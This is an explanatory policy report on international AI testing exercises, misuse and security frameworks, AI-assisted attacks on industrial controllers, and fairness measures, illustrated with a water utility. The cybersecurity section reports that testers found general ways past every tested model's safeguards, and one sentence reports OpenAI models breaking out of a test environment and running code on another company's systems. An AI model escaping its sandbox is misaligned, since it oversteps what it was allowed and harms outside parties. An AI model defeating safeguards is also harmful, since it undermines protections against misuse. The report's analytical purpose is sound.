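The International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran its first testing exercise as a trial, to find out whether three teams could run the same test in the same way. It used two of the benchmarks even though it knew they were probably too easy to separate good models from better ones.

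The third exercise was the largest, and the United States did not take part. Singapore led the work on data leaks and fraud, which used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. Two AI models acted as agents, two others judged whether the agents had behaved safely, and people who spoke each language checked those judgments. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the agents passed about 40% of the time in English. The best result in any language was about 57% for one agent and 35% for the other, compared with up to 99% in an earlier test of ordinary conversation. The gap suggests that agents are harder to make safe, but it does not measure how much harder because the two exercises used different tasks and models.

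The judges disagreed with the human reviewers in 23% and 28% of cases, and in most languages they were too lenient. Suppose human reviewers pass 40 of 100 runs. If a judge disagrees on 23 and errs only on the lenient side, it passes 63. A regulator that relied on the judge would conclude that the agent was safe in most runs, while one that used human reviewers would conclude that it was unsafe in most.

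In the cybersecurity part, teams from the UK, Australia and the EU ran two models on the same hacking tasks and changed one setting at a time. When they increased the randomness of the output, one model became less accurate and the other hardly changed. Doubling the limit on how much text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, produced almost no extra successes. The agents also ran into software faults in the test environment on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed, so some of those failures may have been due more to the environment than to the model.

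*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found no later joint test. The pass rates are for models from mid-2025, so they are a poor guide to today's agents. The lessons about method have lasted better, and some resemble the guidance in the network's first best-practice document, completed in July 2026 (NAAIMES, 2026). The document tells outside evaluators how to choose a test, keep results comparable and get the best performance out of a model before judging what it can do. It builds on a NIST draft, AI 800-2, so the United States has shaped the common method even though it did not take part in the largest test.

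None of the three exercises tested AI that controls physical equipment, so their methods would help the utility test its chat assistant but not its pump controller. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* argues that a test should reflect the setting in which people will use the system. For the assistant, that would mean testing it with real alarms from the utility's own control room, which no international benchmark contains.

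### China, Japan, Singapore and South Korea

China takes part in the international standards committee SC 42 but is not a member of the institutes' network. In September 2025 its national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework. The framework separates risks in the technology itself, such as a model that attackers can manipulate, from risks in its use and from wider effects on society, such as lost jobs. It suggests grading a risk by where people use the AI, how capable the AI is and how many people it reaches. It also puts more weight than the first version on keeping advanced AI under human control.

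The framework is guidance, but China also has standards that are more specific than most Western ones. GB/T 45654, which took effect in November 2025, covers the security of generative AI services. The provider draws at least 1,000 questions at random from a test bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. Another standard, on labelling AI-generated content, is mandatory.

GB/T 45654 sets a fixed number, which is easier to check than an instruction to choose a suitable threshold. The answers it treats as unacceptable include discrimination, breaches of privacy and political content that Chinese law prohibits, so another country could borrow the sampling method but would have to write its own questions. China has also adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a national standard. A Chinese supplier and a German one can therefore follow the same rules for managing AI, even though their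 models have to pass very different tests.

The other three countries have all made crosswalks to NIST's framework, alone or with NIST, but they rely on law to different degrees.

| | Main documents | Legal force | Crosswalk with NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | AI Guidelines for Business (2024) and the AI Promotion Act (2025) | Voluntary guidelines, and an act without fines | Terms and concepts, both in 2024 |
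| Singapore | AI Verify, a testing framework with software tools | Voluntary | The AI RMF in 2023, the generative AI profile in 2025 |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, and a guidebook on trustworthy AI | Binding act with small fines, voluntary guidebook | The guidebook, in December 2024 |

Japan's government relies mainly on companies to cooperate, while Singapore's focuses on giving them tests they can run. South Korea's approach is closest to the EU's. It requires suppliers of "high-impact" AI in fields that include energy and drinking water to manage risk and provide for human oversight. The South Korean crosswalk would be only partly useful to the pump controller's supplier, because it covers the guidebook and not the act.

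### Accepting another country's assessment

Mutual recognition means that one country accepts an assessment made in another, even if their rules differ. A 1998 agreement between the EU and the United States, for example, allows an American laboratory to check certain telecommunications equipment against European requirements. Finland and Singapore have accepted each other's security labels for smart devices since 2021.

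Article 39 of the AI Act similarly allows an assessment body outside the EU to check high-risk AI if its country has an agreement with the EU and the body is as competent as a European one. No such agreement appears to exist for AI, and one would do little for infrastructure AI, because providers assess those systems themselves.

ISO/IEC 42001 certificates come closest to being accepted across borders, because national accreditation bodies have long-standing arrangements for recognizing each other's work. A buyer in Canada may therefore choose to accept a certificate from an accredited auditor in Japan.

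Before they could safely go further, governments would need tests that give the same result in two laboratories, assessors they trust, and limits similar enough for a pass in one country to mean something in the other. The joint tests show that testing of AI agents is still far from producing such consistent results. It would be much easier to start with a simple forecasting model.

### Talks in 2026

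In March 2026 the countries that support the Hiroshima code adopted an action plan in Tokyo. After the US midterm elections in November, the EU renewed its push for a global agreement on AI. According to a Financial Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission hopes the Democrats' victory in Congress will make a deal more likely. The Commission is working through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and three campaign groups have asked EU leaders to support it. None of these proposals yet gives suppliers a common rule to follow.

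### Should countries harmonise?

The usual argument for harmonising is that it saves money. Suppose the supplier pays €100,000 for tests in each of five markets, or €500,000 in total. If 70% of the tests were the same everywhere and each country accepted the results, the supplier would pay €70,000 once and €30,000 five times, a total of €220,000. The saving would matter more to a small company than to a large one. If countries didn't accept the results, a crosswalk would still save reading time, but the supplier would need all five sets of tests.

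Common methods also make evidence comparable. If one country counts every forecast error as an incident and another counts only injuries, nobody can tell which has the safer systems. Harmonising can close gaps too, because without it a supplier whose controller fails in one country may sell it in another. Swift (2024) reports in *Need for global AI safety-testing harmony voiced at initial meeting* that participants at the network's first meeting wanted to avoid a "patchwork" of national regimes.

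Agreement weakens a standard, however, because the text has to be acceptable to those who want the least. The many recommendations in ETSI's standard are easier to accept than firm requirements would have been. A common minimum does no harm if countries can add to it, but governments may find it hard to justify asking for more once companies can say they comply with an international standard.

Countries that share a test also share its blind spots. Suppose five countries each use a different test, and each test has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous fault. If the chances were independent, all five would miss the fault about once in 3,000 times, compared with once in five if they all used the same test. Real tests resemble each other, so the advantage of variety is smaller than this, and it disappears if the country that finds the fault tells nobody. It is probably best for countries to use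 different tests but record and share the results in the same way.

Rivalry between countries makes it harder to agree on shared standards. NIST's *Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) SI Program* page lists among the program's aims making the United States "preeminent" in AI standards and countering adversaries' growing influence. A government that sees standards as a contest has a reason to oppose a good text written by a rival. Technical committees have often resolved such disputes, as China's adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 shows, but they find it easier to agree on management routines than on what an AI model may output.

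Countries would also lose the chance to learn from each other's choices. South Korea has binding duties for AI in drinking water, while Japan has an act without fines. In a few years, comparing the two could help show whether the duties prevent failures or mainly produce paperwork. This would work only if both countries counted failures the same way, so a common definition of an incident would be more useful now than a common limit on risk.

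## How the frameworks deal with misuse

Countries have to agree on what misuse is before they can count incidents of it in the same way. People use the word for three different problems, and a different organisation can do the most to prevent each one.

| Problem | Main source of the definition | Who can do most about it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably foreseeable misuse: someone uses a product outside its intended purpose, in a way the supplier could have expected | The EU's AI Act and the draft standard prEN 18228 | The product's supplier |
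| Malicious misuse: someone uses a capable model to cause harm | NIST's draft guide AI 800-1 | The model's developer |
| Attack on an AI system: someone makes the system fail or leak information | NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning | The supplier and the operator |

### The three definitions

Article 3(13) of the AI Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that does not follow the intended purpose but may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The draft risk management standard copies this definition and adds two notes, which iTeh Standards reprints. The first note clarifies that the definition covers the behaviour of all relevant types of user, and the second that the misuse can be intentional or unintentional.

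The supplier's claims help to determine what counts as misuse, because the intended purpose includes what the supplier promises in sales material as well as in the instructions. If the supplier advertises in a brochure that the forecasting model "runs your pumps for you", an operator who accepts every recommendation is arguably using it as intended. The supplier's marketing department should therefore read the risk assessment.

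The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025) defines misuse risk as the risk that someone will deliberately use a model to cause harm. The guide is for developers of large general-purpose models. It covers serious threats to public safety and national security, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, but not accidents. NIST stopped taking comments on this second draft in March 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, and appears never to have published a final version.

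Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit the way machine-learning systems learn from data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea et al., 2025) sorts these attacks partly by the attacker's goal: making the system unavailable, making its output wrong or extracting private information. NIST's November 2026 draft of the next edition (Hamin, 2026) keeps the overall scheme, and NIST describes the draft as focused on attacks against AI agents. Comments are due by 18 December. The 2025 edition does not recommend how much risk to tolerate, so an operator can use it to find threats but not to decide which to accept.

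The taxonomy also includes "misuse" as an attacker's goal. In slides from 2025, Vassilev defines this as deliberately getting around the technical restrictions that a generative system's owner places on its use. A person who defeats a model's safeguards to get help with a crime is therefore both attacking the model and maliciously misusing it. Someone who gets the same help from a model without safeguards is only misusing it.

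### Testing the boundaries on three cases

The forecasting model is advisory, and its instructions tell operators to check each recommendation, but a night-shift operator has fallen into the habit of accepting all of them. This is reasonably foreseeable misuse, and the supplier should design for it, for example by having the model pause and require a reading from the operator when conditions are unusual. The utility shares the responsibility if it has cut the night shift to one person who has no time to check the recommendations.

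Asking a general model for help with an intrusion is malicious misuse if the customer wants to break into a water utility, but legitimate if the utility hired the customer to test its defences. The developer usually sees the request and some account details but not the contract, so it has to infer intent. Verifying security professionals and giving them wider access is a reasonable compromise between refusing all such requests, which would leave defenders with worse tools, and accepting them all, which would help criminals. However, it favours large firms because they can easily prove who they are.

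An intruder who alters pressure readings so that the model makes a bad forecast is attacking the AI system. If the intruder alters the readings to fool the operators, and the model happens to use them too, it is closer to an ordinary cyberattack. In both cases the utility sees a wrong number on a screen, as it does when a sensor freezes in cold weather.

The risk estimate depends heavily on whether a failure is accidental or deliberate. In the earlier calculation, a second sensor caught nine freezes out of ten because two sensors rarely freeze together. An intruder who can alter one reading may be able to alter both, in which case the second sensor gives no protection. A hardwired pressure switch with its own sensor protects against both the fault and the attack. An operator should therefore review its controls twice, once for accidents and once for an attacker who knows what the controls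 are.

NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 with more than 400 participants. The findings, announced in NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), cover cyberattacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. In the first hour a utility often can't tell these causes apart, so if a reporting form requires the cause first, many answers will be guesses. It would be better to start with what happened and which evidence the utility has kept. Further work includes clarifying what developers, deployers and users each have to do after an incident.

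### How developers manage malicious misuse

Anthropic published a framework for dangerous capabilities in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Under all three, the developer decides in advance which capabilities would be dangerous, tests for them, and applies stronger protection when a model has or might have them. NIST AI 800-1 describes much the same process in more detail.

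**Threat scenarios.** Before training a model, the developer lists who might misuse it, which tasks they would have to complete, where the model could help and what harm would follow. It forecasts the model's abilities from similar models already in use. The U.S. AI Safety Institute wants developers to estimate marginal risk, which is the risk the model adds beyond that posed by existing tools.

Suppose a criminal group has to complete three tasks to disrupt a pumping station, with success rates of 50%, 20% and 10%, so that 1% of its attempts succeed. An AI model that raises the second rate from 20% to 60% triples the overall chance to 3%. If the utility has made the last task impossible, the attack will fail even with the model's help. The model's developer cannot know how well thousands of utilities have protected themselves, so it can only roughly estimate the success rate for the last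 task.

The developer then sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and decides which protection each would require. A threshold might be a model's ability to carry out most steps of an intrusion without expert help. The guide lets the developer decide how much risk is tolerable, as prEN 18228 lets suppliers decide.

**Evaluations.** Developers start with quick automated tests that can show a model lacks an ability. If the results are unclear or worrying, they move on to slower, more realistic tests. Evaluators should try to get the best performance out of the model, because attackers will. They should also allow for any difference in resources between themselves and attackers. If a red team (testers who act as attackers) fails after 40 hours, that is weak evidence that a group with 4,000 hours would also fail.

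**Safeguards and security.** The developer can remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests and block suspicious ones. It also has to protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's filters. According to the guide, a developer that relies on secrecy should halt development if it cannot manage the risk of theft.

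**Staged access.** A developer can first release a model to a small group and widen access as evidence accumulates. If the model is good at finding software flaws, the first users could be security specialists who fix the flaws before everyone else gets the model. This would help the utility only if its two engineers received the patches in a manageable order.

Filters for misuse have the same problem with false alarms as machine monitoring, but on a much larger scale. Suppose a developer handles 100 million conversations a day and 100 of them involve a planned attack. A filter that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000 produces 90 real alerts and about 100,000 false ones. If a second, slower check catches 90% of the real cases and clears 99% of the false ones, 81 real alerts remain among about 1,080, which a human team could review. The guide recommends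 tiered checks like these because they save money and because fewer people then read private conversations.

**Incident reports.** Finally, the developer publishes its methods and results, and shares verified cases of misuse with other developers and incident databases. It should also promise not to sue or ban researchers who report flaws in good faith. A researcher who expects a lawsuit will probably keep quiet or publish the flaw anonymously, in which case criminals can learn about it at the same time as the developer.

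The guide's authors admit that none of this can guarantee that nobody will misuse a model.

### The same chain in the EU code of practice

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks large enough to affect the whole market or society. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to meet these duties in its chapter on safety and security. The European Commission says this chapter applies to only a small number of companies. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign in July 2025, but companies that don't sign must still show that they comply with the Act.

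| Step | What the code expects of a developer that signs |
|---|---|
| Threat scenarios | Scenarios for at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model |
| Capability thresholds | Measurable risk tiers, defined in advance |
| Evaluations | Tests that bring out the model's full abilities, normally with outside evaluators |
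| Safeguards and security | Safeguards that hold up under pressure, and protection of the weights against theft |
| Staged access | One of the measures a developer can choose to reduce risk |
| Monitoring | Collection of evidence after release, including from independent researchers |
| Incident reports | A first report within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five for a serious security breach such as stolen weights |

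The developer describes all this in a safety and security framework that covers models in development as well as those on sale. The law firm Kennedys says the developer should complete a full assessment before it puts a model on the market. According to the European Commission, the developer must also give the people responsible for risk enough staff, money, information and computing power.

Developers still choose how much risk they accept. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that setting the tiers in advance at least stops them from adjusting their tolerance just before a release. This helps because a team that has spent a year and a great deal of money on a model is badly placed to decide, in the week of the launch, how much danger is acceptable. But a developer can still revise its tiers between models, so the Commission should compare successive versions of each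 framework.

Models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The code also does little for the utility directly, because the developer reports to the Commission's AI Office rather than to the utility. An early warning that criminals were using a model against water systems would help the utility more than a copy of the developer's framework.

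### Three state laws and a federal arrangement

California and New York require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, and Illinois has a similar law. The details below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| | Starts | Notable duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Incident reports within 15 days; protection for whistleblowers |
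| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Incident reports within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 |

New York's deadline is the more useful one for a utility, since an attacker who has succeeded once may try the same thing elsewhere within days. A published framework shows what a developer intends to do, and Illinois's audit can show whether the developer did it.

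California's law concentrates on catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Most misuse that a water utility has to fear is much smaller. If criminals used a model in 4,000 separate attacks that each cost $300,000, the total damage would be $1.2 billion, but each attack would fall far below the threshold. A high threshold keeps minor reports from overwhelming regulators, but someone still has to add up the small cases, and quarterly totals from each developer would be enough for that.

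The federal government relies on access to models instead of published documents. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government can examine leading models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that this is a licensing system in practice.

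Government testers can use classified knowledge about attackers that no private auditor has, which is a strong reason to involve them. The weakness is secrecy. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. Some test details should stay secret because attackers could use them. But if the criteria for delaying a release are also secret, developers can't plan for them, and outsiders can't tell whether the government delayed a model because it was dangerous or for some other reason.

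### The August 2026 warning about industrial controllers

On 19 August 2026, five US agencies warned that attackers were using AI to write tools for finding and accessing poorly protected Siemens S7 controllers, which are widely used in industry (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, 2026). The most targeted sectors included energy, water, chemicals, food and manufacturing.

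The agencies judged that the attackers were probably exploring their targets and preparing to disrupt them later. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, at George Mason University, likewise describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks. The agencies did not say who was behind the activity. Two weeks earlier, dozens of water utilities in at least 12 states had reported intrusions that allegedly involved Iranian attackers (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*).

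This is malicious misuse of AI against ordinary equipment. The target needs no AI of its own, so a utility that had not bought the forecasting model would face the same threat. A risk assessment that starts from the utility's inventory of AI systems would miss it. The assessment has to start from the equipment and cover who might attack it and with what help.

AI mainly reduced the time and expertise the attackers needed. The recommended defences are familiar: keeping an inventory of controllers, installing security patches, keeping controllers off the internet, restricting access and watching for unusual activity. Many owners may not realise that their controllers are exposed, because an outside contractor set up the remote access. The utility should ask both its contractors and its own staff whether any controllers can be reached from the internet, and check their answers by scanning its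 network.

Brian Proctor, who runs a company that tests industrial security, told Greig that operators need a plan for losing control of a controller. The utility already needs largely the same plan for a failed AI system, including staff who can run the pumps manually and a pressure switch that no remote user can change. The OT Cyber Coalition, which held four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, also wants US policy on AI security to make resilience a central aim.

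### How much AI helps attackers, and how well safeguards hold

Evidence about AI's help to attackers comes from real cases, from tests of models working alone and from studies of people working with models.

Real cases show what criminals do with AI, but investigators know only about the ones they detect. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report from the US Congress's audit office, describes an attack in February in which a person with little skill used several commercial AI services to break into many devices that had weak passwords and no second login step. In a June case, an attacker used several AI agents to test malicious software against security products. GAO also found that AI helps defenders find flaws and search large amounts of network data. AI therefore helps both sides, but a utility with few engineers will benefit more slowly than an attacker who can choose the weakest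 of many targets.

Tests of models are easier to repeat. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute found that the models it tested completed apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks about half the time, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. Those models are now a year old, and newer ones are much more capable. Realistic tests can also cause the kind of harm they are meant to measure. In July 2026, as described earlier, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and ran code on another company's systems.

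Studies of people measure "uplift", or how much more they achieve with a model than without it. These studies come closest to measuring marginal risk, but small ones can't detect moderate effects. Suppose 20 novices attempt a task with a model and 20 without it, and five succeed in the first group but only two in the second. The model seems to more than double the success rate, but even if it made no difference, chance would put at least five of the seven successes in the first group about one time in five. A developer could truthfully report "no significant uplift" from such a study, but the result would be very little evidence that the model doesn't help.

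In the same UK report, the institute found general ways past the safeguards of every system it tested. However, for two models released six months apart, the time its experts needed to do this for biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours. The increase helps a lot against casual misuse but only a little against a well-funded group. Protection also varied a lot between models and between types of harmful request, so strong safeguards against biological misuse are poor evidence that a model will refuse to help attack water systems.

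Safeguards also have to be judged together with monitoring. Seven hours of repeated attempts gives a developer that is monitoring the account time to notice and close it. A developer that reports only whether its safeguards eventually failed leaves out how long they lasted and whether it noticed the attempts, which are probably more important.

### Can anyone set thresholds before harm occurs?

Developers' frameworks, the EU code and NIST AI 800-1 all depend on the developer being able to recognise a dangerous ability before anyone uses it to cause harm. To do this, the developer has to anticipate the ability, detect it in tests and act on the result.

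The first two conditions are often only partly met. The U.S. AI Safety Institute acknowledges that developers struggle to predict which abilities a model will have, and that test results may not hold in the real world. A test can overstate a model's abilities if the model passes a simple version of a dangerous task but would fail in realistic conditions, or understate them if the model fails because the evaluators gave it poor tools.

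Abilities can also grow between tests. If an ability doubles every eight months and a developer tests for it once a year, it will be 2.8 times as great at each test as at the last. A model could be well below the threshold in January and its successor well above it by December. Even an unchanged model becomes more useful to attackers as they learn to use it and build better tools around it.

A developer doesn't have to know exactly when a model becomes dangerous if it adds safeguards before it is sure. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter protection to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached a threshold for help with weapons. NIST AI 800-1 recommends a similar safety margin, with a larger one when the harm would be more severe or the estimate is less certain.

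Waiting for harm would also be a worse way to choose a threshold, because the first clear evidence of biological risk might be an attack that kills thousands. With ordinary cybercrime, however, developers can learn from many small incidents and adjust, so it is odd that the frameworks use thresholds for both risks in much the same way. The August warning was about faster script-writing, a modest kind of help that might never reach a threshold for catastrophic ability.

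The premise is sound enough to justify setting thresholds early and adding protections when a model reaches them. It does not show that a model below every threshold is safe to release without monitoring. It also does not help with the third condition, because a developer whose rival has just released a similar model has a strong reason to interpret its own test results as reassuring.

### Open-weight models

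Much of this chain depends on the developer running the model on its own computers. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and the developer can't see what people do with their copies, close a criminal's account or force anyone to install an update. People can also retrain a copy to weaken its safeguards. The developer therefore can't carry out the continuous monitoring and updating that NIST recommends for AI security on these copies, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute warns that options for taking a model back are severely limited once its weights are public.

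Open weights also have benefits for infrastructure. A utility can run an open-weight model on a computer in the plant with no internet connection. It could test one version thoroughly and keep using it for years, without the supplier changing it. Independent researchers can also examine the model. A ban on open weights would take these advantages away from defenders, while some attackers would keep the copies they already had.

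A series of open models can raise risk substantially even if each one adds little to what people can already download, which is the usual argument for releasing them. If each new model adds 10% to the risk from the one before, eight releases more than double it. Developers should therefore compare a new model with a fixed baseline as well as with its latest competitor.

The EU code exempts some free and open-source models from its documentation duties, but only if they pose no systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. A developer of a highly capable open model therefore has to do more of its safety work before release. It can filter dangerous material from the training data, test the model with its safeguards removed, and offer it first as a hosted service to see how people misuse it. If the tests show a serious danger, the developer can keep the weights private, a decision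 it can later reverse, unlike releasing them.

Closed models' safeguards also lose much of their value once an open model has the same abilities. If that happens nine months after a closed model's release, its safeguards have given defenders about nine months to prepare. A utility could use that time to take its controllers off the internet, change the factory passwords and practise running the pumps by hand.

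## How the frameworks deal with systemic bias

Southbank can get worse service than Northside even if nobody misuses an AI system and every part of it works as designed. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022) sorts the causes of bias into three categories. NIST published the report (Special Publication 1270) as voluntary guidance ten months before the AI RMF.

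| Kind of bias | Where it comes from | Example at the utility |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic | Procedures and practices of institutions that favour some groups and disadvantage others | For decades the utility has replaced pipes first where customers complain most |
| Statistical and computational | Samples that do not represent the population, or errors in how a model processes data | With few sensors in Southbank, the forecast error there is 12%, against 4% in Northside |
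| Human | Systematic errors in people's thinking | An engineer assumes that a district with few complaints has few problems |

Systemic bias can occur without prejudice. According to Schwartz and colleagues, it can arise because most people simply follow existing rules. They also count it as systemic bias when people with disabilities cannot easily use infrastructure, such as a fault-reporting service that only takes telephone calls and so excludes many deaf residents.

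Most technical remedies deal with statistical bias. The utility could install more sensors in Southbank and reduce the forecast error to 4%, but the district would still have old pipes if the utility kept allocating its replacement budget according to complaints. The utility also cannot rely on a human reviewer to correct this, because the reviewer may share the engineer's assumption. Schwartz and colleagues warn that being aware of a bias does not give people control over it, and that no AI system can have zero risk of bias.

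Systemic bias is easy to confuse with what the AI Act calls systemic risk, which threatens the whole market or society. Slow repairs in one district are a systemic bias but far too small to be a systemic risk, while a failure that cut off every district equally could be a systemic risk without any bias.

### A repair model that learns from complaints

Suppose two districts, Northside and Southbank, each have 100 leaks a year. Northside's residents report 80 and Southbank's report 40. The utility can afford 60 repairs, and it trains a model on past reports to decide where to send its crews. The model predicts twice as many leaks in Northside, so the utility makes 40 repairs there and 20 in Southbank, although the two districts need them equally.

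The utility's own records would show no disparity, since it repaired half of the reported leaks in each district. But it repaired 40% of all leaks in Northside and only 20% in Southbank. In hiring, US enforcement agencies use a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, which treats a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The rule does not apply to leak repairs, but by the same measure Southbank's repair rate is only 50% of Northside's. If the utility counted only reported leaks, the ratio would be 100%.

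The unequal repairs then affect later data. Suppose some of Southbank's residents stop reporting leaks because nobody comes, and the utility retrains the model every year:

| Year | Reports, Northside | Reports, Southbank | Repairs, Northside | Repairs, Southbank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| 2 | 80 | 30 | 44 | 16 |
| 3 | 80 | 20 | 48 | 12 |

By the third year Northside gets four times as many repairs, even though each district still has 100 new leaks a year. The model would seem accurate throughout, because the utility checks its predictions against the same reports. Collecting ten years of reports instead of one would not help, since every year's reports have the same gap.

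The utility needs evidence that does not depend on residents calling. Suppose engineers inspect randomly chosen streets in Southbank and find 20 leaks, of which residents had reported eight. This suggests a reporting rate of 40%, so the 40 reports in the first year stand for about 100 leaks:

40 ÷ 0.4 = 100

An estimate from 20 leaks is rough, and the true total could plausibly be anywhere from 60 to 210. But even 60 is well above the 40 in the records. A similar inspection in Northside would give the utility a reason to start by splitting the crews equally.

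### Evidence from cities and storms

Real residents also report problems at different rates. These rates are hard to measure because a street with no reports may have no faults, or may have faults that nobody has reported. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2024) addresses this by using repeat reports of the same problem. Once one person has reported a fallen tree, researchers know it is there, so the speed at which other people report the same tree shows how readily the neighbourhood reports problems.

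The three researchers applied this method to more than 100,000 reports in New York City and more than 900,000 in Chicago. They found that people in some neighbourhoods reported similar incidents substantially faster than people in others, and that these differences were linked to residents' social and economic circumstances. A water utility could use the method cheaply if it kept duplicate calls about the same leak. It would still need some inspections, because a leak that nobody reports produces no duplicates.

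Power restoration is also unequal. *Socioeconomic Vulnerability and Differential Impact of Severe Weather-Induced Power Outages* (Ganz, Duan and Ji, 2023) examines eight hurricanes that cut power to more than 15 million customers in the United States between 2017 and 2020. Each step down a ten-step scale of counties' socioeconomic status was associated with outages about 6% longer, an average of nearly three extra hours.

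This association between counties does not prove that any power company discriminated. Companies commonly restore hospitals and other essential sites first, then the lines that serve the most customers. That rule reconnects the most people per hour of work, but it can put the same sparsely populated areas last after every storm. A company could defend this kind of systemic bias, at least in part.

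The two studies show that an AI model that decided where to send crews would learn from unequal data. Neither study involved such a model, so they don't show how much a real one would add to the inequality.

### Three measures of fairness

To test a model for bias, the utility first has to choose what should be equal. Three measures are common:

- **Demographic parity:** the model selects the same share of each group.
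- **Equal error rates:** the model misses the same share of real cases in each group, and wrongly flags the same share of the others. Specialists call this equalised odds.
- **Calibration:** a score means the same thing in each group. If the model gives some pipes a 30% chance of leaking, about 30% of them leak in both districts. For a model that only answers yes or no, the nearest equivalent is equal precision, which means that its "yes" answers are right equally often.

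Suppose the utility buys a second model to predict which sections of pipe will leak within a year, so that it can replace them first. This time the districts really do differ, because Southbank's pipes are older:

| | Southbank | Northside |
|---|---|---|
| Sections of pipe | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Sections that will leak | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Missed | 100 | 40 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
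| Precision (share of flags that are right) | 80% | 80% |
| Miss rate (share of leaks missed) | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate (share of sound sections flagged) | 20% | 5% |

The model has the same precision and miss rate in both districts, but a household in Southbank with a sound pipe is four times as likely to have its street dug up as one in the other district.

Better engineering cannot remove this difference while the other figures stay the same, as Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). Let p be the base rate (the share of sections that will leak), v the precision and m the miss rate. The model correctly flags a share p × (1 − m) of all sections. For each correct flag there are (1 − v) ÷ v wrong ones, and these all fall on the share 1 − p of sections that are sound. Therefore:

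False positive rate = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − v) ÷ v × (1 − m)

Southbank: 0.5 ÷ 0.5 × 0.2 ÷ 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.20

Northside: 0.2 ÷ 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.05

If the base rates differ, the false positive rates can be equal only if the precision or the miss rate differs. The only exceptions are a model that never wrongly flags a pipe and one that never correctly flags any. The engineers could flag fewer pipes in Southbank to lower its false positive rate, but the model would then miss more real leaks there.

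Demographic parity would make things worse here. If the utility flagged 350 sections in each district, it would miss at least 150 leaking sections in Southbank and replace at least 150 sound ones in Northside, even if it knew which sections would leak.

Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, a tool that some US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS had wrongly labelled 45% of Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. The tool's developer replied that its scores were equally predictive for both groups. Both claims could be true because the two groups had different recorded reoffending rates.

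The word "recorded" matters because arrest records have the same weakness as leak records. In the repair example, the districts had equal numbers of leaks but different numbers of reports. Correcting the data would remove the difference in base rates, and with it the conflict between the measures. An organisation should therefore check how it counts cases before debating which kind of fairness to give up.

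### What a framework can settle

A framework cannot make the three measures agree when the base rates really differ, but it can require an organisation to choose a measure before seeing the results, explain the choice, publish the figures for each group and test the model against something better than complaints. Those requirements would prevent a supplier from calculating several measures and advertising the one that looks best.

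The choice should depend on who suffers from each kind of error. For pipe replacement, a missed leak is usually worse than an unnecessary hole in the road, so the utility should probably aim first for equal miss rates. If it used a model to detect meter tampering, a false accusation would be the more serious error, so equal false positive rates would matter more. Southbank's residents might see either case differently, so the utility has good reason to ask them before it signs the contract.

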